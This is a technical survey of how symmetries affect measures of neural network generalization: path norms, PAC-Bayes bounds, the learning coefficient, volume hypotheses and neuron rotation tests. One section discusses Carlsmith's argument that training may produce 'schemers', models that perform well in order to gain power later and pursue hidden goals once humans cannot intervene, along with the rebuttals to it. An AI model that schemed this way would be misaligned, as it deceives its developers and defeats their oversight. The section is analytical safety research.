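The number of parameters is the same at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) only because it is the same at every setting of a given architecture, so it can't distinguish a network that learned a general rule from one with the same architecture that memorized its examples. It can also change while the function stays the same. For example, max(0, x) needs only two weights in the one-neuron network, but the two-neuron network a₁·max(0, w₁x) + a₂·max(0, w₂x) can compute it with four.

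The sum of squared weights, w² + a², does distinguish settings, but it is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1), which lie on the same orbit. One repair is to use the smallest value on the orbit. Since w² + a² − 2|aw| = (|w| − |a|)² is never negative, that value is 2|aw|, which rescaling doesn't change. Weight decay pulls training towards the point where the sum is smallest, so the plain norm may be a fair measure for networks trained that way. In an MNIST network with 100 hidden neurons, Granziol found that weight decay raised accuracy on held-out images from 94.4% to 96.7%, even though the minimum got sharper, with the overall size of the Hessian rising from 0.12 to 0.16.

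Rescaling a neuron doesn't change the path norm. A path runs from an input to an output through one neuron in each layer, and each bias starts a path of its own. The path norm is the sum, over all paths, of the product of the absolute values of the weights along the path. Rescaling a neuron multiplies one weight on each path through it by c and divides the next by c, so no product changes. In the two-weight network, the path norm is |aw|, which is 1 at every perfect solution. In a ReLU network, if no input changes by more than h, no output changes by more than h times the path norm.

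The path norm still isn't a property of the function. If a₁w₁ = 2 and a₂w₂ = −1 in the two-neuron network, with both incoming weights positive, the network computes max(0, x) but its path norm is 3.

The full list of signed path products holds more information than their sum. Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, note that the list and the signs of the weights together determine the function of a ReLU network. The weight pairs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both have the path product 1, but the first computes max(0, x) and the second −max(0, −x). Recent work they cite extends path products to networks with pooling and skip connections, and uses them for generalization bounds and pruning. That covers many image classifiers but not attention, where function-preserving changes mix weights instead of scaling them. In the width-2 attention head from the adaptive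 sharpness example, the same sum of products is 1 when W_V and W_O are both (1, 0), and 21 for the equivalent pair (1, 1) and (11, −10).

### PAC-Bayes bounds

A PAC-Bayes bound is a guarantee about error on new data that depends on how far training has moved the weights from a prior guess. Choose a prior distribution P over the weights before seeing the data. After training, choose a posterior Q, usually a cloud around the trained weights, and make predictions with networks drawn from Q. With probability at least 1 − δ over the n training examples,

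error on new data ≤ training error + t/(8n) + [KL(Q‖P) + log(1/δ)]/t,

where both errors are averages over Q and t is a positive number fixed in advance. With 50,000 examples, a divergence of 5,000 and a well-chosen t, the extra terms come to about 0.22. A divergence of 20,000 doubles that to 0.45, and above about 100,000 the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing.

Applying the same invertible map to P and Q leaves the KL divergence between them unchanged, as does a change of coordinates. *Hessian based analysis of SGD for Deep Nets* (2019) uses this to derive a bound that rescaling doesn't alter, provided the prior is rescaled along with the trained weights.

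The usual prior, however, is a fixed Gaussian centred at zero, which brings the weight norm back into the divergence. Rouchouse and colleagues show this with the two-weight network. Let P be a standard normal distribution for each weight, and let Q be normal around the trained weights with standard deviations |w| and |a|. On the curve aw = 1, the divergence is exactly w² + a² − 1, so it is 1 at (1, 1) and 99.01 at (10, 0.1), even though both posteriors give the same distribution over functions.

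The bound holds for every posterior at once, and rescaling Q changes neither error term, so we can rescale Q after training to minimize the divergence. Rouchouse and colleagues prove that for a Gaussian prior centred at zero the best rescaling is unique, and they give an algorithm that converges to it. The proof uses the logarithms of the scale factors. In the two-weight network, scaling (1, 1) by c = e^z gives a divergence of e^(2z) + e^(−2z) − 1, whose only minimum is at z = 0.

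The experiments used MNIST networks with 25,000 to 1.5 million parameters and a CIFAR-10 network with 5.2 million. The divergence typically fell to about a quarter of its original value and the bound to about half, which brought some previously useless bounds below 1. Comparing distributions of path products and signs would give a bound at least as tight, but it is impractical to compute because a product of normal variables isn't normal and paths that share weights aren't independent.

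The optimized bound survives reordering and positive rescaling. It still depends on the choice of prior.

### Bayesian evidence

Smith and Le answered the rescaling counterexample in 2018 with a related Bayesian argument. The evidence for a model is the probability it assigns to the training data, averaged over the prior:

Z = ∫ e^(−nL(θ)) p(θ) dθ,

where L is the average negative log-probability per example. Under a change of coordinates, the prior density and the volume element change by opposite factors, so Z stays the same. Moving a trained network along its orbit can't affect Z either, because Z is an average over all weights and doesn't refer to any particular setting.

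Z is hard to compute, so Smith and Le approximated the loss around one minimum by a quadratic. According to Granziol, the resulting penalty for sharpness depends on log(hᵢ/γ) for each Hessian eigenvalue hᵢ, where γ is the weight decay coefficient, treated as the precision of a Gaussian prior. Converting the prior along with the weights leaves the ratio unchanged, but engineers normally keep γ fixed, so Granziol argues that rescaling can still change the result. For example, with γ fixed at 0.01, half the logarithm for the steep direction is 2.6 at (1, 1) and 4.6 at (10, 0.1).

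Adding weight decay to the loss partly solves this problem. The point (10, 0.1) is then no longer a minimum, because moving along the orbit toward the balanced point (1, 1) reduces the penalty. The quadratic approximation therefore applies only near (1, 1). This gives one value per orbit, but only because the prior selects one point on it.

More fundamentally, as Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, the approximation uses the logarithm of the Hessian's determinant, which is undefined when any eigenvalue is zero. They add that patching the approximation works only for a mild kind of degeneracy. Watanabe developed singular learning theory for models where many settings of the weights give the same function. It replaces the determinant with a quantity that doesn't require a quadratic minimum.

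### How fast the low-loss region shrinks

Let V(ε) be the volume of the weights near a minimum whose loss is within ε of it. For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ·(log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where λ is the learning coefficient, m is a whole number called the multiplicity, and c is a constant. A small λ means that the region shrinks slowly as the tolerance tightens.

The losses w² + a² and w²a² both have a minimum at (0, 0). The region where w² + a² < ε is a disc of area πε, so λ = 1 and m = 1. The region where w²a² < ε is a cross along the two axes. The part of the cross inside the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1 has area 4√ε·(1 + ½ log 1/ε), so λ = ½ and m = 2.

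| Tolerance ε | Area for w² + a² | Area for w²a² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.031 | 1.32 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00031 | 0.224 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000031 | 0.0316 |

Apart from a factor of ½, the second loss is that of a linear network awx whose target output at x = 1 is 0. It is minimized when either weight is zero, whatever the value of the other. Every entry of the Hessian at the origin is zero, so the weights would seem unconstrained there if we looked only at curvature.

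If the loss is quadratic in r independent directions and flat in the rest, λ is r/2, so Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) treat 2λ as an effective parameter count in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*. A direction in which the loss rises as the fourth power adds ¼ to λ instead of ½. If the loss is a product of even powers, such as w²a⁴, λ is one divided by the largest exponent, here ¼.

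At each perfect solution of the two-weight network, the loss is steep in one direction and flat in the other, so λ = ½ and the effective parameter count is 1. Within a disc of radius 0.05, the low-loss strip has an area of about 0.2√ε around (1, 1) and 0.028√ε around (10, 0.1). The constant c is seven times smaller at the sharper minimum, but the exponent is the same, so λ doesn't measure this kind of sharpness.

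### Why λ survives a change of coordinates

A smooth invertible map multiplies each small volume by the absolute determinant of its derivative matrix. Near a given point, that factor lies between two positive constants c₁ and c₂, so the new volume lies between c₁V(ε) and c₂V(ε), and the exponent of ε doesn't change. In the coordinates p = aw and q = w, for example, areas near (1, 1) stay about the same and areas near (10, 0.1) become about ten times larger, but both still scale as √ε.

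Lau and colleagues prove this invariance for any smooth map with a smooth inverse that gives matching points the same loss. Such maps include changes of coordinates, the rescaling of neurons and the invertible matrices inside attention heads. No sharpness measure above covers as large a class without a specially chosen metric. The invariance holds only in the limit, and V(ε) is not invariant at any fixed tolerance.

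A smooth change of parameters is guaranteed to preserve the learning coefficient λ only if its inverse is also smooth. The substitution w = u³ is smooth and invertible, but its inverse is not smooth at 0. It turns the loss w² into u⁶ and lowers λ from ½ to 1/6.

Two settings can also compute the same function without any such map between them. For example, a network aw²x with a desired output of 0 has loss proportional to a²w⁴. The network outputs zero at both (w, a) = (1, 0) and (0, 1), but λ is ½ at the first and ¼ at the second. To assign a single λ to the function, one has to take the smallest λ among all the settings that compute it.

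Description length has the same form. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, construct a code in which a sender transmits a model and then the data encoded with it. The code gives a model fewer bits if a larger volume of weights computes nearly the same probabilities, so it describes the function and not one setting of the weights. For n examples, the message exceeds the ideal length by

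λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term.

In a model with d independent parameters, the leading term would be (d/2) log n. With λ = ½, increasing the number of examples from a thousand to a million adds only about five bits. This gives the old link between flatness and short descriptions a firmer basis, but emphasizes the number of constrained directions instead of curvature.

### Estimating λ near a trained network

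Nobody can measure the volume of a region in a billion dimensions directly. Lau and colleagues instead sample weights w near the trained weights w*, with probability proportional to

exp(−τL(w) − ½γ‖w − w*‖²).

The first term favours low loss, and the second keeps the samples nearby. The sampler, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), takes gradient steps on small batches and adds random noise. The estimate is τ times the average rise in loss over the samples. Each steep quadratic direction contributes ½ to this estimate, and summing over directions gives λ.

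The tether uses Euclidean distance, so the estimate can depend on the parameterization even though λ does not. For a quadratic loss, the estimate is half the sum of τhᵢ/(τhᵢ + γ) over the Hessian eigenvalues hᵢ. With τ = γ = 100, it is 0.33 at (1, 1) and 0.50 at (10, 0.1), although the true value is ½ at both points. Raising τ to 10,000 brings both estimates to about 0.50.

Lau and colleagues tested a small ReLU network under rescaling over eight orders of magnitude, and the estimated learning coefficient stayed the same. But they set the sampler's step sizes by hand to match each rescaling, because otherwise the steps would have had to be tiny. They say that in practice the step sizes would have to be learned. The experiment shows that the estimator can reproduce the invariance when the rescaling is known and the step sizes are matched to it, but doesn't show that it will do so for a network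 whose history of rescaling is unknown.

In deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, where the theoretical values are known, the method's estimates closely matched them. No such value is known for a ResNet on CIFAR-10, but higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all went with lower estimates and higher test accuracy. That fits the theory, but the same training choices often lower ordinary sharpness, and the formula above shows that lower curvature can lower the estimate even when λ is unchanged.

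Convergence can also be slow. For w²a², the exponent measured from the area at ε = 0.0001 is 0.41, and it doesn't reach 0.49 until ε is around 10⁻⁴³. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, notes the same downward shift when sampling this loss. Bushnaq and colleagues accept the dependence on scale and define λ at a chosen tolerance, though they say that how to choose the tolerance is still an open problem. For the loss c²w² + w⁴ with c = 0.1, the exponent is close to ¼ for tolerances well above 0.0001 and close to ½ for tolerances well below it.

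λ is defined only at a minimum, and trained networks are often not at one either. Cai calculates that on a slope with no curvature, the usual estimate is negative, and the slope and the tether determine its size. An alternative based on the variance of the loss avoids negative values but includes noise from the small batches. In five MNIST runs, the raw variance fell between epochs 40 and 100. After Cai subtracted the noise, which made up 77.5% of the variance at epoch 40, all five curves had a trough in mid-training and then rose. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) adds that the sampler's finite step size probably biases the estimate.

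Bushnaq and colleagues suggest replacing the training loss with the squared difference between the outputs of the altered and original networks. The trained weights are then a minimum by construction. The new loss also distinguishes between functions that have the same average training loss but make different mistakes.

### Estimates on language models

Urdshals and colleagues compared λ estimates with compressibility in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of language models with public training checkpoints. They rounded the weights to fewer and fewer allowed values until the loss had risen by 0.5. Models with higher estimates needed more bits per weight. The relationship was linear over much of training, with an R² of 0.98 for the checkpoints included in the fit.

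This is useful support for the estimates, since no one knows the true λ of a large transformer. But the support is weaker than the R² suggests, because both quantities rise during training, and two rising curves from one run will usually correlate. Rounding also depends on the coordinates. Engineers rotate the residual stream to make a model easier to round, but the rotation doesn't change λ, so rounding can't be used to check whether the estimates are invariant. Urdshals and colleagues warn that the estimates are sensitive to the sampler's settings and probably differ from the true values.

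*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) reports a more worrying result from a study of how Pythia-1B completes nested brackets at all 154 of its checkpoints. Under standard settings, SGLD moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the samples weren't near the trained network in any useful sense. When the tether to the trained weights was strong enough to prevent this, the estimate reflected only the tether.

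They therefore examined one attention head or feedforward layer at a time and kept only samples that hardly changed the predictions. The estimate then came almost entirely from curvature, with terms beyond the quadratic contributing about 0.03% of it at a typical setting. It also never levelled off, as it would have if it had reached λ. When τ rose a hundredfold at a fixed tether, the estimate grew about sixteenfold, because a growing number of weakly curved directions contributed to it.

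In that range, the number is a count of Fisher eigenvalues above a threshold, and eigenvalues depend on the coordinates. Inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between a head's value and output matrices would generally change the count without changing the function the model computes. Ji and colleagues measure each weight change relative to the typical size of the weights in the same matrix, which removes some of the dependence on coordinates, and they list their use of fixed coordinates as a limitation.

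The estimates can still be informative. At the final checkpoint, the estimates for the model's 144 components had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the effect of deleting each component. On brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16. The estimates from SGLD runs that strayed far from the trained weights also tracked when the model learned the distance to the last open bracket, which none of the local measures did. So a quantity other than λ may be a good signal of what a model is learning, but experiments have to show that it is useful, and the invariance theorem doesn't apply to it.

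### What λ says about generalization

For a Bayesian learner, a theorem links the learning coefficient λ to generalization. Under its conditions, the expected excess error on new data, measured as a KL divergence, is about λ/n for a large number n of training examples. Lau and colleagues estimated λ at around 1,000 for an MNIST classifier with 1.86 million parameters. With 60,000 training images, λ/n would be about 0.017. Replacing λ with half the parameter count, its value for a regular model, would give 15.5.

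But neural networks are trained by gradient descent, which depends on a starting point and step size that a Bayesian learner does not have. Because initialization affects training, two diagonal networks that start from equivalent weights can learn different functions, and λ does not account for this. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls it a central open question whether the theory predicts which solutions gradient descent selects. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) studies noisy training with small steps and cites growing evidence that moves to more degenerate solutions are associated with better generalization. Its results require analytic loss functions, so networks with activations such as ReLU would need a separate theory.

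A low λ also doesn't mean a function is simple in any absolute sense. Lau and colleagues give the example w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ is the identity function, f₂ is a random lookup table and w lies between 0 and 1. The lookup table has λ = 1/16 and the identity has λ = 1/2, because the architecture gives far more volume to weights near zero. They conclude that a bias towards low λ wouldn't by itself explain why networks learn simple functions, although they think λ might track a more general kind of simplicity in realistic networks.

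The main limitation of λ for safety is that it depends on the data used to measure it. If we add a neuron to the two-weight network so that it computes a·max(0, wx) + b·max(0, −x), and train it only on x = 1, the new neuron is never active. Training therefore doesn't constrain b, and λ is ½ whatever b is. At x = −1 the output is b, which could be anything. If the data also included x = −1 with desired output 0, λ would rise to 1. Without that example, λ is lower, but how the network behaves on new inputs is less certain.

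## Counting arguments about what training produces

When the training data don't determine how a network behaves on new inputs, some people predict its behaviour by counting. They argue that if most of the networks that fit the data have some property P, then training will probably produce a network with P. People have used such arguments to predict that large networks will overfit, that they will generalize well, and that advanced AI systems will deceive their developers. But "most" has no meaning without a way to measure sets of networks, and different measures can give opposite answers.

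### The principle of indifference

Suppose we know only that a number θ lies between 0 and 1. If every value of θ is equally likely, θ is below ½ with probability 0.5. But θ is below ½ exactly when θ² is below ¼, so if every value of θ² is equally likely instead, the probability is 0.25. Both calculations apply the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities when we have no reason to favour any of them.

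*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026), a blog post, applies the best-known version of this problem, Bertrand's paradox, to AI. The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle depends on how we draw the chord. It is 1/3 if we pick the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord at right angles to it, and 1/4 if we pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. The post concludes that "random" means nothing without some knowledge of the sampling process. If a computer draws θ uniformly, the answer to the first puzzle is 0.5, and it stays 0.5 when we switch to θ², because θ² is then not uniform.

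### Carlsmith's argument for scheming

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls a model a schemer if it performs well in training as a way of gaining power later. For example, a model with some unrelated long-term goal might cooperate so that training doesn't change the goal, and then pursue it once humans can no longer intervene. The counting argument has four steps:

1. A model that performs well without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. If developers reward it for collecting gold coins, it has to value coins, the reward itself, or something that almost always comes with coins.
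2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, such as making paperclips or staples, provided that scheming is a good way to achieve it.
3. In this sense, more schemers than non-schemers perform well in training.
4. So, other things equal, we should expect SGD to select a schemer.

Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and doubts its last step, which treats SGD as equally likely to select any of the models. Counting restaurants is a poor way to predict where Bob eats if he prefers Mexican food, even if the town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. Selection can also overcome a very large numerical advantage. Suppose there are 2^100 schemer goals for every non-schemer goal, and one step of gradient descent can halve the possibilities. A hundred steps favoring non-schemers would then cancel the advantage, and a large training run may have a million steps.

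Carlsmith puts more weight on a "hazy" version. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up as a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have a good reason to think that training avoids it. Carlsmith's overall estimate is about 25% for a capable, goal-directed model trained with standard methods, though it also rests on other arguments. Carlsmith grants in a footnote that the space of goals is probably infinite, so the argument needs a measure rather than a count.

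### The same argument predicts overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied with a parallel argument whose conclusion is false. In that argument, a network that generalizes has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do anything on new inputs. More functions therefore overfit than generalize, so we should expect SGD to overfit.

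Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit the training data perfectly. Only roughly one in 10^185,000,000 of those functions gets at least half of the other problems right, yet the real network generalized.

The architecture can also represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new examples, so its limits don't explain why trained networks generalize. Belrose and Pope cite experiments that rewarded networks for failing on held-out data. These "poisoned" networks had nearly perfect training accuracy but did no better than chance on new examples, and their weights were often close to those of networks that generalize. Belrose and Pope blame the counting argument's failure on the principle of indifference, which they reject altogether.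 They put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at about 0.1% or less.

The main answer to the overfitting argument is that we should count ways of implementing a function rather than functions, as the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger says in the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. Suppose every program is 1,000 bits long and any bits it doesn't use can take any value. A program that draws a straight line through the data uses 100 bits, so 2^900 programs compute that one function. A program that stores the data in a table uses 600 bits, so there are at most 2^400 of these, though each could compute a different function. The line programs outnumber the table programs by a factor of at least 2^500, so counting programs doesn't predict overfitting. Steven Byrnes, another commenter, calls counting and simplicity two sides of the same coin for this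 reason.

This supports counting as a method, but not every counting argument. One commenter quotes a talk in which Hubinger counts the models of each kind and finds "essentially only one" that shares human values by having the same internal structure. That can't be a count of weight settings, because reordering and rescaling neurons gives every network a huge number of equivalent settings. Hubinger also grants that extending the argument from programs to neural networks involves many assumptions that could be wrong.

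A 2023 experiment that came up in the same debate suggests what goals training can produce in practice. Langosco and colleagues trained a network to play a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The network learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels fixed this, although countless stranger goals would also have fitted the new data. However, this network was far too simple to scheme.

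### Four measures

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things.

| What is measured | Effect of changing the weights' coordinates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Goals, as described in words | None | Splitting or merging descriptions changes the count |
| Functions from inputs to outputs | None | Ignores how many weight settings compute each function |
| Weight settings, by ordinary volume | Changes the answer | The volume is often infinite |
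| Weight settings, by their probability at initialization | None, if the distribution is converted too | Describes only the start of training |

Carlsmith's premises concern goals described in words. Reparameterizing the network doesn't change the number of such goals, but "wants paperclips" can be one goal or a million, depending on whether we distinguish paperclips by size and colour. The overfitting argument counts functions. That count is well defined if there are finitely many inputs and outputs, but it predicts the results of training very badly. If the outputs are real numbers, it is hard even to define a uniform distribution over functions.

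Counting weight settings by volume brings back the problem with θ and θ². Carlsmith points out that a computer can store only finitely many settings, so they could be counted directly. But the usual number format has as many values between ¼ and ½ as between 1 and 2, although the second interval is four times as long. A direct count therefore over-represents small weights relative to volume, and it depends on the number format.

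The initialization distribution is the rule for drawing the starting weights. Suppose we draw both weights of the two-weight network from a standard normal distribution. When w > 0, the network computes a line of slope aw for positive inputs. The slope is then within 0.1 of zero with probability 0.218 and within 0.1 of one with probability 0.027. If we counted slopes uniformly, the two ranges would be equally likely. So the architecture and the initialization together favour some functions over others before training begins.

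These probabilities are the same in the coordinates p = aw and q = w, provided we convert the distribution too. Drawing p and q from standard normal distributions instead would give different probabilities, but that would be a different training setup, which could produce different networks. The initialization distribution is a principled choice because it is part of how someone trains a network, so we don't have to invent a distribution to express our ignorance.

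### Measuring the volume around a trained network

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, try to measure this probability for real networks. They start from the trained weights and move in a straight line in a random direction until the network's predictions differ from the original ones by a KL divergence of 0.01. The neighbourhood is the set of all weights they can reach this way, and its "local volume" is the probability that a random initialization falls inside it.

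The ordinary volume of a neighbourhood is a known constant times the average of rⁿ, where r is the distance to the edge in a random direction and n is the number of weights. A few rare, long directions contribute nearly everything to that average, and random sampling misses them. Suppose a neighbourhood is an ellipsoid in a million dimensions, with radius 1 along half its axes and 10 along the rest. Its volume equals that of a ball of radius 3.16, but almost every random direction gives a distance of about 1.41, so an estimate from such samples is too small by about 350,000 orders of magnitude.

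Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by sampling flatter directions more often and then correcting for the uneven sampling. They find these directions from the running averages that Adam already keeps. The chance that an estimate is too high by m orders of magnitude is at most 10^(−m), so a large overestimate is extremely unlikely. The estimates are therefore reliable lower bounds, but Scherlis and Belrose don't know how far the estimates fall below the true values.

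For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimate is one in 10^360,000,000. That is about 39 bits per weight, more than the 32 bits a computer commonly uses to store one. The excess could come from the underestimation, or from trained weights that lie far from where initialization usually puts them. The estimated volume shrank during training, as expected if the model was learning more detail.

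They also compared an ordinary image classifier with 3.4 million weights to a poisoned one. The poisoned network had the larger estimated volume for much of training, but the smaller one after about 30,000 steps, when its errors on new images grew. This fits the idea that networks that generalize badly have smaller volumes. The evidence is limited because it comes from a single architecture and dataset, and because the estimates are lower bounds, which may not rank the networks in the same order as their true volumes.

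A local volume, like the box in flat minimum search, describes one setting of the weights, not the function. With standard normal initialization, the probability density at (1, 1) is about 2 × 10^21 times the density at (10, 0.1). Reordering neurons adds little to the function's total probability, since even a layer of 1,000 neurons has only about 10^2,568 orderings, which is negligible compared with 10^360,000,000. Regions that compute the same function in unrelated ways could matter more. Fan and colleagues make the related point that many small minima can together outweigh a few large ones.

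### Does training follow volume?

Even a perfect measurement of volume would predict the result of training only if training tends to end in large regions. The volume hypothesis is that, among the weights that fit the training data, those that generalize well occupy far more volume than those that don't, and that this is why SGD finds them.

Scherlis and Belrose separate the two ingredients. Let A and B be two regions of weights with low training loss. Then

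log [P(A)/P(B)] = log [V(A)/V(B)] + log [D(A)/D(B)],

where P is the probability that training ends in a region, V is the probability that initialization falls in it, and D is P divided by V. The last term measures how strongly training favours A beyond its volume. In Carlsmith's example with 2^100 schemer goals, the volume term favours schemers by 100 bits, and a preference worth 100 steps of training cancels it.

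In the strongest form of the hypothesis, training draws weights from the Bayesian posterior, so D is equal for regions with equal loss. This is exactly true in some simple cases. If a linear model starts from normally distributed weights with equal variances, gradient flow moves each starting point to the nearest solution that fits the data perfectly, and the endpoints are distributed like the starting weights conditioned on fitting the data. Nothing guarantees this for deeper networks, where equivalent starting points can even lead to different functions. Scherlis and Belrose think the strong form is probably false for real networks. They find a weaker form plausible, in which volume governs which basin the weights end up in but not where they end up within it.

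Experiments have given mixed results. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) measures how often SGD finds each function and compares this with the function's posterior probability, for several standard networks and datasets. The two correlate well, and the paper concludes that SGD isn't the primary source of the preference for simple functions. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, directly measured volumes in the weight space of a small network that learned to separate spirals. Among weight settings with no training errors, the most common kind had very high test accuracy. But Peleg and Hein (2024) drew random weights until the network fitted its training set of up to 32 examples, and the resulting networks generalized worse than ones trained with SGD.

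Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suggest that the amount of data explains the conflict. They used networks in which every weight is +1 or −1, so "most settings" refers to a literal count. Even the smallest network has 2^75,958 settings, too many to list, so they used a random walk that flips a few weights at a time and avoids combinations of training and test accuracy it has already visited often. They estimated how common each combination is from how strongly the walk has to avoid it to visit all combinations equally.

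The table shows how many percentage points higher test accuracy is for a network produced by small-batch gradient training than for a typical random network that also fits all the training examples.

| Data and network | 30 examples | 300 examples | 600 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 27.4 | 11.7 | 6.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 16.7 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| MNIST, wider | 27.1 | 14.9 | 10.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 24.6 | 7.3 | 8.4 |
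| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 17.5 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 25.6 | 14.9 | 11.7 |

The advantage shrinks a lot between 30 and 300 examples, which supports Pakman and colleagues. Between 300 and 600, it grows slightly in three of the six cases, although with full-batch training it falls in five of the six. So it isn't clear that the advantage would disappear with more data. Ordinary networks also differ from these in having continuous weights and far more examples.

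*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that, for a simplified model called matrix factorization, the volume hypothesis fails when the network is wide relative to its depth and holds when it is deep relative to its width.

Trained networks can also differ from networks sampled by volume that have the same test accuracy. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compares the two on modular arithmetic, using AdamW for training. After both had memorized some new, noisy data, the sampled networks kept about 95% accuracy on the original task, while the trained ones dropped to about 75%. In that experiment at least, AdamW did not produce typical examples of networks that solve the task.

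Volume seems to explain a good part of why networks generalize, but the optimizer has its own effect, which varies in size with the data and the architecture.

### What this leaves of the argument for scheming

In terms of initialization probability, Carlsmith's third step is the claim that schemers occupy more volume than non-schemers among the weights that do well in training. None of these experiments measures either volume, and counting possible goals is a poor substitute for measuring them. A million times as many goals adds about 20 bits to the volume term, whereas a difference of a hundredth of a bit per weight adds 310,000 bits in a network of 31 million weights. The comparison therefore depends much more on how tightly each kind of behaviour constrains the weights than on how many goals we can name.

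Carlsmith agrees, based on a rough calculation, that specifying a goal takes little information. Pointing to one of 2^50 concepts that a model already has takes at most about 50 bits on average. Schemers also need extra reasoning, to decide to play along and to watch for opportunities, and Carlsmith guesses that this disadvantage outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal. Byrnes replies that a very capable AI would already have the ability to plan and deceive, so we shouldn't count that ability against scheming. If so, the disadvantage could be small.

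The success of deep learning refutes the prediction of overfitting because overfitting shows up on test data. But a schemer would deliberately do well on ordinary tests, so high test accuracy is compatible with schemers occupying a large share of the volume or almost none of it.

A commenter on *Counting arguments in AI safety* defends a more modest claim, that friendly goals are rare under almost any measure that doesn't have them built in. The post's author replies that this is a counting argument about measures, and compares it to one about evolution. Of all the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as clever as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. When selection is strong, we can infer little about the outcome from how rare it was before selection. But evolution favours legs because they are useful, and training can favour a friendly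 goal over a schemer's only if the difference affects the loss or the optimizer is biased towards one of them. The counting argument does support the claim that good performance in training isn't enough to show that a model has the intended goal, but we can't use it to calculate the probability that the model is a schemer.

Scherlis and Belrose hope that volume estimates could eventually help detect hidden behaviour such as scheming. They used these estimates to tell a poisoned network from an ordinary one, using only training images on which the two behaved alike. One could test the idea further by training pairs of models, one with a known hidden behaviour and one without, and comparing their volumes. Because of the rescaling symmetry, both models' weights would need to be on the same scale first.

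## Whether individual neurons are special

Flatness, weight norms and volumes each describe a whole network with one number. To find out how a network reaches its answers, researchers look at its parts, often single neurons, and write descriptions such as "this neuron detects table lamps". These descriptions assume that single neurons are the network's units of meaning.

The alternative is that any direction among a layer's activations is as meaningful as any other. A direction is a weighted sum of the activations, and a neuron is the case where one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. A layer of 256 neurons has 256 such directions and infinitely many others. If the others match human concepts just as often, a description of neuron 17 is no more informative than a description of a random weighted sum of all 256 activations.

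We can test whether individual neurons are special by rotating a layer's activations. If we multiply the activations h by a random rotation matrix Q, and have the rest of the network start by multiplying by Qᵀ, the output stays the same for every input, but each coordinate of Qh mixes all the neurons. Suppose cats give the activations (1, 0) and dogs give (0, 1). After a rotation by 45 degrees, cats give (0.71, 0.71) and dogs give (−0.71, 0.71). The second coordinate now responds equally to both, although the two coordinates together still separate cats from dogs. If neurons are special, a random rotation should make the coordinates harder to interpret; otherwise it should make no difference on average.

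### Rotation tests on image classifiers

Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that the images that most strongly activated single units were as coherent as those that most strongly activated random combinations of units. The default view was still that single units were not special in 2017, when *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues) replaced judgement by eye with a count of the visual concepts that units detected.

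Their images had labelled regions for 1,197 concepts, such as objects, materials and colours. For each unit, they set a threshold that its activation exceeds at 0.5% of image positions, and compared the regions above the threshold with the labelled regions for each concept. They counted a unit as a detector of its best-matching concept if the overlap was more than 4% of the combined area. That is lenient, but they report that other cut-offs left the ranking of networks stable. A layer's score is the number of different concepts its units detect. Reordering the units doesn't change the score, and neither does multiplying one by a positive number, because its threshold scales by the same factor. These are the symmetries of a ReLU layer, so any change in the score under rotation comes from mixing the units.

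"Network Dissection" looked for units that detect recognizable visual concepts in a version of AlexNet, an early image classifier, trained to recognize places. It tested the 256 units of conv5, the last convolutional layer. After a random rotation, the layer had 80% fewer detectors, and the number fell gradually as the rotation increased. The rotated layer supports classification exactly as well as the original, so good classification does not guarantee interpretable units.

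The disagreement with the 2013 result may come from the different measures. A direction's top few images can look coherent even when it also responds to many other things, but those other responses lower its overlap score.

Godfrey and colleagues offer an explanation based on the symmetries of the ReLU, which reorder and stretch the neuron axes. Stretching the first axis leaves the direction (1, 0) unchanged but turns (1, 1) into (2, 1), (3, 1) and so on, depending on the amount of stretch. They prove that if every ReLU symmetry maps a finite set of directions to itself, then every direction in the set lies along a neuron axis. The layer's symmetries alone therefore determine the neuron axes.

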